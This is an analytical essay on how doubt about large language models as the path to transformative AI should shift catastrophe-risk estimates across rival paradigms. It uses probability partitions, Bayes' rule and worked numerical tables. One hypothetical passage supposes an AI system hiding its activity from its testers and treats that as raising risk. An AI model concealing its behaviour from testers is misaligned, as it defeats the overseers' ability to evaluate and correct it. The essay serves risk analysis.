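# Where probability goes when one route to advanced AI becomes less likely, and what that does to overall risk

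## Dividing AI risk by how the AI is built

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually depend on an assumption about how developers will build it. The most common assumption today is that advanced AI will develop from large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Many researchers have doubted that LLMs can lead to world-changing AI. Should someone who comes to share that doubt worry less about AI, or more?

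There are two common views of what follows if LLMs are unlikely to lead to advanced AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) says that general intelligence must then be far off, leaving plenty of time to make it safe. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that somebody will build advanced AI by another method, and that doubt about LLMs is no reason to expect this to go well.

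Neither answer follows from the doubt alone. Probabilities over a complete set of possibilities add up to 100%, so someone who lowers the probability that advanced AI will come from LLMs by twenty percentage points has to add those points to other possibilities. They can go to a rival way of building AI or to advanced AI not arriving in the period that matters, and the effect on risk may be very different in the two cases. Working out the effect requires a list of the possibilities, and some of the terms in that list need to be defined first.

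### Terms

An AI paradigm is a broad way of building AI, defined by its learning method and its architecture (the layout of the system's parts). LLMs are one paradigm. An older one involved hardly any learning. For example, researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and wrote the answers as hundreds of if-then rules (*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, 2026).

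Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the world radically. This is a different bar from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people define in different ways. OpenAI counts as AGI a machine that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026), an article in the German trade publication etailment, reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of LLMs, defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. The same system could meet OpenAI's definition but not LeCun's, so two people who agreed on every fact about it might still disagree on whether LLMs lead to AGI.

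Catastrophe means an outcome in which AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Estimates of its probability depend heavily on the exact definition. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023) reports his breakdown as 22 points for takeover by AI, 9 for further extinction risk from AI or the rapid change it brings, and 15 for other failures during that change, such as a permanent dystopia. Counting only takeover would give less than half the total. Any of these definitions works for comparing paradigms, as long as the same one applies to all of them.

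A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The horizon is the date up to which arrival and catastrophe count, and changing it can greatly change the estimate of risk. Suppose someone feels sure that LLMs will fall short and that a successor will come in about 2045. With a horizon of 2035, they put nearly all their credence on no transformative AI, and their estimate of risk may be tiny. With a horizon of 2060, they put nearly all of it on the successor, and the estimate may be large, even though their beliefs about the technology are the same.

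### A partition with four members

A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. For the question of how the first transformative AI gets built, four members are enough:

- LLMs and their close extensions produce it.
- Agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning produce it.
- A paradigm that nobody has described yet produces it (the catch-all).
- No transformative AI arrives by the horizon.

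In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour earns it more reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger at chess than Stockfish, the engine that grandmasters train against, without studying any example games. David Silver, who led that line of research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that intends to take the method much further, without imitating human data at all. This category also includes brain-like AGI, Byrnes's name for a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, chiefly by reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world. Nobody knows how to build it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains to be discovered, and offers the brain as proof that one can exist. Brain-like AGI is listed here rather than in the catch-all because there is at least an outline of how it would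 work.

The line between LLMs and reinforcement-learning agents is blurry, because developers now also train LLMs with a great deal of reinforcement learning, on tasks such as coding and mathematical proof where a computer can check the answer. These models still count as LLMs because most of their knowledge comes from text and other data that humans made, as Transformer points out, and the later training refines how they reason over it. If reinforcement learning came to supply most of a model's knowledge, the model would count as a reinforcement-learning agent, though it might be hard to say when it became one.

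LeCun's proposed design, another rival to LLMs, has one part that learns to predict the gist of what it observes rather than the exact words or pixels, and another that acts and learns from the consequences. That makes it fairly close to brain-like AGI. Neurosymbolic AI, which joins an LLM to explicit rules and concepts, is best treated as a close extension of LLMs. A design close to neither LLMs nor brain-like AGI, such as a machine made wholly of hand-written rules, can go in the catch-all.

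The members of the list have to be mutually exclusive, so it concerns the *first* transformative AI. Several paradigms might be capable of producing transformative AI, but only one can do so first. A person could sensibly think that LLMs have a 70% chance of being good enough, given time, and that reinforcement-learning agents have a 60% chance. These numbers can add up to more than 100% because both paradigms might be good enough, so they can't be used to divide up a total risk. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in a footnote, where the forecast that LLMs will stall can be replaced by the weaker forecast that they will slow down so much that another path gets there first. A paradigm can therefore be better in principle and still deserve little credence if LLMs are likely to get there before it.

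An LLM that discovers its own successor is hard to classify. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that LLMs don't need to overcome all their own limits, because a scaled-up model might do the research that overcomes them. He doubts that this will happen soon. The successor's paradigm came first if the successor is what changes the world, but LLMs came first if they had already changed the world radically by doing the research.

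The list also has to cover every possibility. In 2015, DeepMind was working mainly on reinforcement learning, and the transformer, the network architecture behind today's LLMs, was two years away. Someone drawing up the list then might well have put reinforcement learning at the top and left out the paradigm that went on to dominate. Only a catch-all would have covered it. The fourth member matters just as much, because without it any probability taken from LLMs would have to go to a rival, and doubt about LLMs could never make transformative AI less likely by a given date.

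Byrnes's 2023 list has six categories, A to F. A and B are both LLMs, and in A, developers need little beyond more scale. C is a broad class of systems that resemble or include LLMs. D and E are quite different algorithms. D still uses deep neural networks (networks with many layers), while E departs from them, as Byrnes thinks the human brain does. Byrnes puts the most weight on E, fairly low weight on A, B and C, and negligible weight on F, at the far end. Byrnes suspects that no other full-time AI risk researcher would choose E.

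The two lists do not match. Byrnes sorts by algorithm, and reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world could fall under C, D or E. Byrnes adds that for safety it hardly matters which. That is a good reason to give such agents a single member, because a partition for estimating risk should separate things that differ in danger and can group those that do not. Byrnes's list also describes what transformative AI will eventually look like, with no date attached. To estimate risk by a given year, it needs a time horizon and a fourth member for transformative AI not arriving by then.

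### What "LLMs will fail" can mean

People who say that LLMs will fail may be making a broad claim or a narrow one. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post separated several positions that people often conflate. The narrowest is that today's method, a transformer trained to predict text, will never reach AGI just by getting bigger. Someone can believe this and barely lower their credence in LLMs as the partition defines them, because the leading developers stopped relying on text prediction alone some time ago.

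A wider position is that the transformer is the obstacle. If so, a language model with a different architecture might succeed, and developers are looking for one. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. If the resulting model still learned mainly from human text, it would count as a close extension of LLMs, and the credence would again stay roughly the same.

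An even broader position is that deep learning as a whole falls short. This would rule out LLMs and most reinforcement-learning agents that anyone knows how to build today, since those agents, like AlphaZero, also use deep networks. That leaves mainly the less conventional sort of brain-like AGI and the catch-all category.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) asks how new a paradigm AGI would need, which he frames as how far back in a family tree one must go to find the common ancestor of LLMs and the first AGI. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor in the transformer (2017), an older one in deep learning (about 2010), and a much older one in the first neural networks (1950s). Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. On Alexander's reading, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while the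 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. Although the two are often quoted together as sceptics, they should be moving their credence to different kinds of AI.

"Fail" is also ambiguous. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the 2023 post regretting the word "plateau". Byrnes meant that LLMs may keep getting better at some things but always remain bad at others, and that transformative AI needs the abilities they lack. Chess engines, for example, are still improving, with each new version of Stockfish easily beating the last, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. Rising benchmark scores do not refute Byrnes's claim unless the benchmarks measure the missing abilities.

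### The dispute in December 2026

Sceptics seemed to be in the majority in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Brookings reports that 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Results since then have mostly favoured the opposite view. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier,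 mainly because the AI was helping with the research, and some experts who had thought this further off changed their minds. Other experts remain sceptical. LeCun repeated the case against LLMs at a conference in Malmö in September 2026, to an audience that mostly agreed. Marcus still objects in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that LLMs are unreliable, though his main complaint there is about money. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position in between, giving a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

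How much these results should change a sceptic's mind depends on what the sceptic doubted. A time horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time, and METR (2026) warned in January that some jobs are worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that performance on real work lags well behind extrapolations of METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. These objections are fair, but they mostly concern the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but that is up from 23% in March. There is stronger evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot handle anything truly new, since AI helped settle a mathematical problem this year that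 had been open for 87 years. A sceptic can still reply that reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked, as they can in mathematics but not in much of life.

On the whole, recent evidence has raised credence in LLMs as the route to transformative AI, so many people are now changing their minds in the opposite direction from the one in the opening question. Overall risk is each possibility's probability multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case, summed over all the possibilities, so the effect depends on where the added probability comes from. If it comes from "no transformative AI by the horizon", overall risk very likely goes up. If it comes from reinforcement-learning agents, overall risk may well go down, provided that LLMs are the less dangerous of the two. A former sceptic about LLMs will probably take probability from both, so the total could move either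 way.

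## The law of total probability and the condition for risk to rise

Adding up risk over a complete list of possibilities is an application of the law of total probability, a basic theorem about chances. For the four ways in which the question of the first transformative AI might turn out, the law reads:

total risk = Σ p_i × r_i

Here i is any one of the four members of the partition, and "none" means no transformative AI by the horizon. A person's credence in member i is p_i, and the four credences add up to 1. The conditional risk r_i is the probability of catastrophe by the horizon if member i is true. Σ means adding up the products p_i r_i for all four members.

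Total risk is therefore an average of the conditional risks, weighted by the credences, so it always lies between the lowest and highest conditional risk. The law doesn't determine the four credences or the four conditional risks, but once a person has settled on them, it determines the total, even if they would have guessed differently.

The conditional risk of "none" is close to zero, since only catastrophes that AI causes count. Treating it as exactly zero keeps the algebra simple.

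### What a shift of credence does

Suppose someone lowers their credence in one paradigm by an amount δ (delta), and the other members receive it in shares w_i that add up to 1. Each recipient gains w_i × δ of credence, which adds δ × w_i × r_i to total risk. The paradigm that lost credence now contributes less, by δ × r_lost. If every conditional risk stays the same, the overall effect is:

change in total risk = δ × (Σ w_i r_i − r_lost)

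The sum inside the brackets is the average conditional risk of the recipients, weighted by how much credence each receives. Since δ is positive, total risk rises exactly when this average exceeds the conditional risk of the paradigm that lost credence.

The size of the shift affects how much total risk changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The starting credences affect the direction only if the shares depend on them, so someone who began with 90% on LLMs can use the same test as someone who began with 30%. The direction depends on how dangerous LLMs are compared with whatever takes their place, not on how dangerous they are in absolute terms.

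"None" is a recipient too, and it pulls the average down. Let s be the share of the lost credence that goes to "none", and let r_alt be the average conditional risk of the paradigms that receive the rest. The recipients' average is then (1 − s) × r_alt. Setting this equal to r_lost gives the break-even share:

break-even share = 1 − r_lost / r_alt

Total risk falls if more than this share of the lost credence goes to "none", and rises if less does. The break-even share is one half when the alternatives are twice as dangerous as LLMs, and two thirds when they are three times as dangerous. If the alternatives are less dangerous than LLMs, the formula gives a negative number, so total risk falls however the lost credence is divided. For someone who thinks LLMs carry no risk, the break-even share is 1, so doubt about LLMs raises total risk unless all the lost credence goes to "none".

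The size of the shift also limits how much total risk can change. Total risk rises most when all the lost credence goes to the most dangerous alternative. The rise is then δ × (r_max − r_lost), where r_max is that alternative's conditional risk. Total risk falls most, by δ × r_lost, when all the lost credence goes to "none". A shift of twenty percentage points therefore can't change total risk by more than twenty points, and it usually changes total risk by far less.

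### A worked example

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They show the arithmetic and are nobody's estimates.

| | Conditional risk | Original credence | After a proportional shift | After a shift mostly to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 10% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 25% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Catch-all | 15% | 5% | 7.5% | 6% |
| None by the horizon | 0% | 15% | 22.5% | 29% |
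| **Total risk** | | **11.75%** | **12.6%** | **11.15%** |

With the original credences, LLMs contribute 6 percentage points of risk (0.60 × 0.10), reinforcement-learning agents 5 points and the catch-all 0.75, for a total of 11.75%. The agents contribute nearly as much risk as LLMs, although their credence is only a third as large.

Now the person cuts their credence in LLMs from 60% to 40%. In the proportional shift, the other three members' combined credence rises from 40% to 60%, so each grows by half. Their average conditional risk is about 14.4%, compared with 10% for LLMs, so total risk rises to 12.6%. Proportional rescaling is standard when evidence rules a possibility out completely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the credence in that possibility drops to zero and the remaining credences scale up until they sum to 1. For a partial loss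 of confidence, this rescaling is only a default, and the reason for the doubt may favour quite different shares.

In the other shift, 70% of the lost credence goes to "none", 25% to the agents and 5% to the catch-all. The recipients' average risk is 7%, and total risk falls to 11.15%. The break-even share for "none" is about 57% in both cases, well above the 37.5% it receives in the proportional shift and well below the 70% it receives in this one. Depending on how the twenty points are divided, total risk could be anywhere from 9.75% to 14.75%.

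Both changes are less than one percentage point. Raising the conditional risk of LLMs from 10% to 12%, with the original credences, would add 1.2 points. With numbers like these, a modest disagreement about how dangerous LLMs are affects total risk more than a large one about whether they will lead to advanced AI.

All of this assumes that the conditional risks stay fixed while the credences change. That is reasonable if the person has learned only about what works. For example, evidence that LLMs cannot learn on the job need not be evidence about how dangerous brain-like AGI would be. But the events that delay one route can also change the risk of the next. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) imagines that an alarming accident turns the world against AI and research loses its funding. Powerful AI still arrives, but more slowly and mostly through AI improving itself. Human understanding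 has lagged behind, so the result is harder to oversee than it would have been. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where the halt in research after the big accidents may have left the world with older and less safe reactors.

When conditional risks also change, the change in total risk includes each of those changes multiplied by the new credence in that member. Small changes can reverse the result. In the shift mostly to "none", total risk fell by 0.6 points. A rise in the conditional risk of reinforcement-learning agents from 25% to 27.4% would cancel that fall, and a larger rise would increase total risk.

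### Two errors

It is easy to reduce a paradigm's contribution to risk and forget to reassign the probability it lost. In the example, LLMs would contribute 4 points instead of 6 with everything else unchanged, and total risk would seem to be 9.75%, but the credences would add up to only 80%. Leaving twenty points unassigned has the same effect on the total as giving them all to "none", which contributes no risk. That makes 9.75% the lowest total that any division of the lost credence could produce, so the mistake can only understate the risk. The figure is correct for someone who believes that nothing else will arrive by the horizon if LLMs fail, but that belief is a strong forecast about every other paradigm and needs its own argument.

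Some experimental evidence suggests that people overlook missing possibilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and one for "all other problems". When a diagram leaves out a branch, the probability of that fault belongs under "all other problems", but people were quite insensitive to what was missing. Cars are far more familiar than future AI, so there is little reason to expect people to do better with AI paradigms.

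The probability of catastrophe through LLMs is only one term of the sum, p_i × r_i for LLMs, so it is also a mistake to infer from a fall in that term that total risk has fallen. The term drops from 6% to 4% in both of the shifts above, but total risk rises in one of them. Someone who says that LLMs will never be good enough to take over the world may be right, but that claim doesn't address the risk from other routes.

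Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found a similar mistake in the way people read scientific reports on very unlikely disasters. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the reader also has to consider the chance that it is flawed. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total comes to just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

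The correction is less one-sided for AI risk. An estimate of one in a billion is so low that almost any neglected case will raise it. With an estimate of 10% for LLMs, the neglected cases can raise the total (reinforcement-learning agents at 25%) or lower it ("none" at zero). They are also much more probable. Ord and his co-authors gave the neglected case a probability of one in a thousand, whereas the alternatives to LLMs start at 40% in the example. Even if LLMs were proved perfectly safe, the total risk would be 5.75%.

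### Total risk and risk given arrival

Total risk includes the cases in which no transformative AI arrives. Risk given arrival leaves them out. It is the probability of catastrophe if transformative AI does arrive by the horizon, and it equals total risk divided by the probability of arrival:

risk given arrival = total risk / (1 − p_none)

In the example, risk given arrival starts at 11.75% / 85%, or 13.8%. It rises to 16.3% after the proportional shift and to 15.7% after the shift mostly to "none", even though total risk falls in the second case. Transformative AI has become less likely in that case, but LLMs, the safest of the three paradigms on these numbers, now account for a smaller share of the cases in which it arrives. If all twenty points went to "none", total risk would fall to 9.75%, its lowest possible value, and risk given arrival would still rise, to 15%.

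By the same algebra, risk given arrival rises when the recipients' average risk exceeds the conditional risk of the paradigm that lost credence, with "none" now counted at the current risk given arrival (13.8% in the example) instead of at zero. This condition is easier to meet, so doubt about a paradigm can lower total risk while raising risk given arrival, but it can never raise total risk while lowering risk given arrival.

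These changes reverse for someone gaining confidence in LLMs. When a former sceptic moves from the last column of the table back to the original credences, total risk rises from 11.15% to 11.75% and risk given arrival falls from 15.7% to 13.8%. They could truthfully say both that AI has become more of a threat and that, if it comes, it is more likely to go well. Two people who each quote one of these figures may wrongly think they disagree.

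### Published estimates

Most published estimates multiply probabilities instead of adding them. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does emerge, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the paper multiplies the four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the failures before it. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each chance of failure is 10%, and rises to about 66% if each is 90%.

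This is the law of total probability with a different partition. In the 50% case, the four kinds of survival have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, each with a conditional risk of zero. The remaining 6.25% is the case where everything fails, with a conditional risk of one. Multiplying the chances of getting past each plateau gives the probability of arrival, and multiplying the chances that alignment and oversight fail gives the risk given arrival. Cappelen and colleagues use this split to challenge optimists. Someone who gives the plateaus at most an 80% chance of saving humanity must give powerful AI at least a 20% chance of arriving, and can keep total risk under 5% only by putting survival given arrival at 75% or more.

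These factors do not distinguish between paradigms, so someone who comes to doubt LLMs may simply raise the chance of a technical plateau. But the mix of paradigms changes as well, which affects risk given arrival. In the example, the correct total risk is 11.15%. Cutting the probability of arrival from 85% to 71% while keeping risk given arrival at 13.8% gives 9.8%, which is too low. The time frame matters too. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and remark that doubts about scaling LLMs may bear more on the next few decades. Over millennia, the failure of one paradigm hardly makes a permanent plateau more likely.

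Joe Carlsmith's estimate has the same gap. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which a later note raises to more than 10%. The first figure is the chance that it becomes feasible to build capable AI that makes plans and understands power. The third is the chance that such systems are much harder to make safe than to make attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects full safety to be very difficult "especially in a paradigm akin to current machine learning", where developers select systems for measurable performance without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Reinforcement-learning agents fit that description, but a machine made of hand-written rules would not. Anyone who lowers the first figure because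 they doubt LLMs may therefore need to change the third as well, up or down depending on what replaces LLMs.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from a project that turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, suggests comparing models that make different technical assumptions about how advanced AI gets built. A sum over paradigms is a simple way to do this. The article's results also show why someone unsure what conditional risk to enter should use the mean. Adding more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's six inputs lowered the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean. The probability of catastrophe corresponds to the mean, so the risk hardly changed either. Someone who thinks a paradigm's conditional risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40% should therefore enter 21%.

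Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list of four survival stories may be incomplete. For example, many powerful and hostile AIs might keep one another in check. If stories are missing, multiplying the probabilities of the four failures gives only an upper bound on risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, since they don't cover every way catastrophe could happen, and Dung recommends using both. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They also mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race without either building powerful AI. If that counts as a catastrophe from AI, "none" carries some risk. Giving it a conditional risk of 1% would raise the break-even share in the example from about 57% to just under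 60%.

A catch-all makes a list complete by definition, but Dung points out that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. Grossi shows how badly this can distort a result when probabilities are multiplied. Adding one unknown survival story with a 50% chance of success halves the 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the unknown contains four such stories, the figure drops to 0.39%. A sum is less sensitive to the unknown, as long as the catch-all is small. With 5% of the credence on undescribed paradigms, total risk in the example must lie between 11% and 16%, whatever their conditional risk. If the person moved twenty points from LLMs to the catch-all, the range would be 9% to 34%.

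## How the reason for doubt decides which paradigms gain

Doubt about LLMs can raise or lower estimates of total risk, depending on how the lost credence is divided among the other possibilities. That division depends on the reason for the doubt. Someone who thinks the world is running out of training data has some reason to expect slower progress across all of AI. If the doubt comes instead from seeing a rival system do what LLMs can't, there is reason to expect that system's approach to lead to advanced AI. Both reasons could result in the same credence in LLMs but very different estimates of risk.

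### When proportional rescaling is right

Proportional rescaling keeps the ratios between the other three possibilities the same. It is correct when we learn only that LLMs fail, which requires the news to be equally probable whichever of those three is true.

This condition is easy to break, because people usually learn that something is false from a source that may have had a choice about what to report. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses an old puzzle about this. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, and A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer names B. If A rules out the case in which B lives and rescales the remaining probabilities, A's chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But the jailer could have named someone whether or not A was going to die, so the answer can hardly be good news for A. If the jailer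 tosses a coin to choose a name when B and C are both going to die, the jailer is half as likely to name B if A is the survivor as if C is, and A's chance of execution stays at 2/3.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to the list of possibilities A started with. The list has to include both what is true and what the source would have said in each case.

The same mistake is possible with AI paradigms. Suppose a panel of experts knows the answer and will publish one true statement, either "LLMs will not come first" or "reinforcement-learning agents will not come first". If both are true, the panel tosses a coin to choose. It publishes the one about LLMs. Rescaling the original credences gives the agents 50%, the catch-all 12.5% and "none" 37.5%, for a total risk of 14.4%. But the panel was certain to publish this statement if the agents come first, and had only a 50%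 chance of publishing it in the other two cases. The correct credences are therefore about 67%, 8% and 25% respectively, and total risk is 17.9%.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that when a source chooses between two overlapping reports like these, rescaling cannot be right for both. It is sure to work only if the possible reports never overlap, so that the truth alone determines which one people hear. News about AI seldom meets that condition. People would have to infer that LLMs had failed from evidence such as a disappointing model, a shortage of data or a rival's success, and each of these fits some alternatives better than others.

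### Bayes' rule over the partition

Bayes' rule deals with news of any kind. It needs a likelihood for each member of the partition, which is the probability of the news if that member is true. Multiply each credence by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all four, so that the new credences add up to 1:

new p_i = (p_i × L_i) / Σ p_j L_j

Here L_i is the likelihood for member i, and the sum is over all members. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Proportional rescaling is the special case in which every member except LLMs has the same likelihood. The rule gives the earlier proportional shift, from 60% to 40% on LLMs, if the news was 4/9 as probable under LLMs as under any other member.

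In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes divides the reasons for doubting LLMs into theoretical and empirical ones. A theoretical doubter thinks the way LLMs are built prevents them from doing what transformative AI would have to do. An empirical doubter extrapolates from what current models can do and thinks data or computing power will run out before LLMs get far enough. The table works through one piece of news that would encourage the empirical doubter and one that would encourage a theoretical doubter who thinks LLMs can't keep learning. The likelihoods, like the credences, are illustrative.

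| | Original credence | Likelihood of a data and compute shortage | Credence after it | Likelihood of a rival that learns continually | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 60% | 0.3 | 37% | 0.3 | 40% |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 20% | 0.6 | 24% | 1 | 44% |
| Catch-all | 5% | 0.8 | 8% | 0.5 | 6% |
| None by the horizon | 15% | 1 | 31% | 0.3 | 10% |
| **Total risk** | **11.75%** | | **11.0%** | | **15.9%** |

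In the first case, developers report shortages of both data and computing power. This would be surprising if LLMs were about to change the world, so LLMs get 0.3. Reinforcement-learning agents can make their own data by acting and observing the results, but they still need a lot of computing power, so they get 0.6. An undescribed paradigm might need little of either. The shortage is least surprising if nothing arrives by the horizon, so the probability of "none" rises from 15% to 31%. Total risk falls to 11.0%. Proportional rescaling to the same credence in LLMs would have shown it rising to 12.8%.

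In the second case, a reinforcement-learning system learns continually, acquiring new skills in use as a person does in a new job. We would expect to see this if such agents were going to come first, but it would be surprising if no advanced AI were going to arrive. The probability that these agents come first more than doubles, to 44%, and total risk rises to 15.9%. This exceeds 14.75%, the highest risk that redistributing twenty points from LLMs alone could produce, because "None" also loses five points and nearly all 25 points go to the agents, the most dangerous paradigm.

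The first result depends heavily on the agents' likelihood of 0.6. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of the brain-like sort would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. His reason is that different learning algorithms get different amounts of ability from the same computing power. Researchers measured such a difference in 2020 between transformers and an older kind of network, and he expects the next paradigm to differ much more. For someone who agrees, a shortage of computing power is almost no evidence against the agents. Raising their likelihood from 0.6 to 1 makes total risk rise to 13.0% instead of falling, and at about 0.73 it stays the same. So two people who lose confidence in LLMs because of the same news about data centres can correctly move their risk estimates in opposite directions if they disagree about how much computing power a different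 paradigm would need.

Purely theoretical doubts about LLMs may come closer to spreading the lost probability proportionally across the other paradigms, since an argument that LLMs lack something need not favour any particular replacement. But most people who make such arguments also name what is missing. Byrnes came to think that reinforcement learning must play a far more central part than it does in LLMs, and anyone persuaded by this should give reinforcement-learning agents more than their proportional share.

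### When the news also changes the conditional risks

In the table, the four credences change and the four conditional risks stay the same. This is called Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for experiences that shift a person's credences without making anything certain. Total risk is then the sum of each new credence multiplied by its old conditional risk. Grünwald and Halpern show that this method agrees with a full application of Bayes' rule exactly when, within each member of the partition, the news is equally probable in every case. For total risk, it is enough that news about reinforcement-learning agents is as probable in the cases where the agents later cause a catastrophe as in the cases where they don't.

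Some news clearly fails this test. Suppose the system that learns continually also hid what it was doing from the people testing it. Suppose too that such a report is twice as probable if agents of this kind will end in catastrophe as if they won't. Even if the credences stay as they are in the last column of the table, the conditional risk of the agents rises from 25% to 40%, because the odds of catastrophe double from 1:3 to 2:3. Total risk is then 22.6% instead of 15.9%. If the system had instead come with a good method for inspecting its goals, the report might be half as probable if the agents will end in catastrophe as if they won't. The conditional risk of the agents would then fall to about 14%, and total risk would be 11.2%, which is lower than before the news. Someone who tracked only the credences would wrongly conclude that total risk had risen, because the most dangerous paradigm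 had become more likely.

The condition can also fail in a subtler way. In a 1986 postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, the philosopher David Lewis points out that it may be impossible to learn a fact without learning something else. Lewis was confident that if President Reagan worked for the KGB, he would never believe it, since an agency able to install a president could surely control the news. But if Lewis had found out that Reagan worked for the KGB, he would have believed it, and his prediction would have been false.

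Estimates of conditional risk can contain the same type of prediction. The 25% for the agents might be based partly on the expectation that they would take everyone by surprise while safety researchers were busy with LLMs. Someone who learns years ahead that the agents will come first has had a warning. If others have had it too, 25% is now too high.

### Success and failure cannot both be expected to raise risk

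Before a piece of news arrives, a person can ask what each possible outcome would do to their estimate of risk. The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how probable each outcome is, has to equal the present estimate. This is known as conservation of expected evidence, and it follows directly from the law of total probability:

risk now = P(news) × risk after the news + P(no news) × risk after no news

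If a piece of news would move the estimate one way, its absence must move it the other way. If we treat the likelihoods for the shortage as actual probabilities, the shortage has a 49% chance of appearing and would lower total risk to 11.0%. Its absence would have to raise total risk to 12.5%, which keeps the weighted average at the original 11.75%. An improbable outcome can move the estimate a long way, but the probable outcome must then move it a little in the other direction.

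If success and failure are the only two outcomes for LLMs, they can't both raise one person's estimate of total risk over the same horizon. It would therefore be inconsistent to claim, about that total, that success would be alarming because powerful AI would be close and that failure would be alarming because something worse would replace LLMs. In the example, learning for certain that LLMs come first would lower total risk from 11.75% to 10%, and learning for certain that they don't would raise it to 14.4%. The reverse holds for someone who thinks LLMs are more dangerous than the average of the other members, "none" included.

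The commentator may have three outcomes in mind: LLMs succeed, they fail and a rival replaces them, or they fail and nothing replaces them by the forecast horizon. The first two could both raise the risk estimate if the third lowers it enough. Some possible evidence should then reassure anyone who holds that view, such as several years in which LLMs stall and no other method improves. The commentator may also have switched between total risk and risk given that advanced AI arrives, which would make the two claims about different quantities. If no result would reassure them, their current estimate is too low by their own reasoning, and they should raise it now.

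### Near and distant relatives

Paradigms share parts, so the likelihood a person assigns to one often commits them to a similar likelihood for another. Scott Alexander's family tree of AI, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, shows which paradigms share which parts. Its latest branches are chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before they answer (2024). If LLMs have a flaw that began at one branch, everything descended from that branch probably has it too, but anything that split off earlier may not. The probabilities of LLMs and their close relatives should therefore tend to rise and fall together.

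In the example, whether total risk rises or falls depends on which paradigms share the flaw. Suppose the 20% on reinforcement-learning agents consists of 15% for agents that use deep networks and 5% for agents that don't. If evidence appears that learning from human text has a ceiling, with a likelihood of 0.3 under LLMs and 1 under everything else, LLMs fall to 31% and total risk rises to 13.0%. If the evidence instead points to a flaw in deep networks as such, its likelihood is also 0.3 under the deep-network agents. LLMs then fall to 38%, the agents as a group stay at exactly 20%, "none" rises to 32%, and total risk falls to 10.4%.

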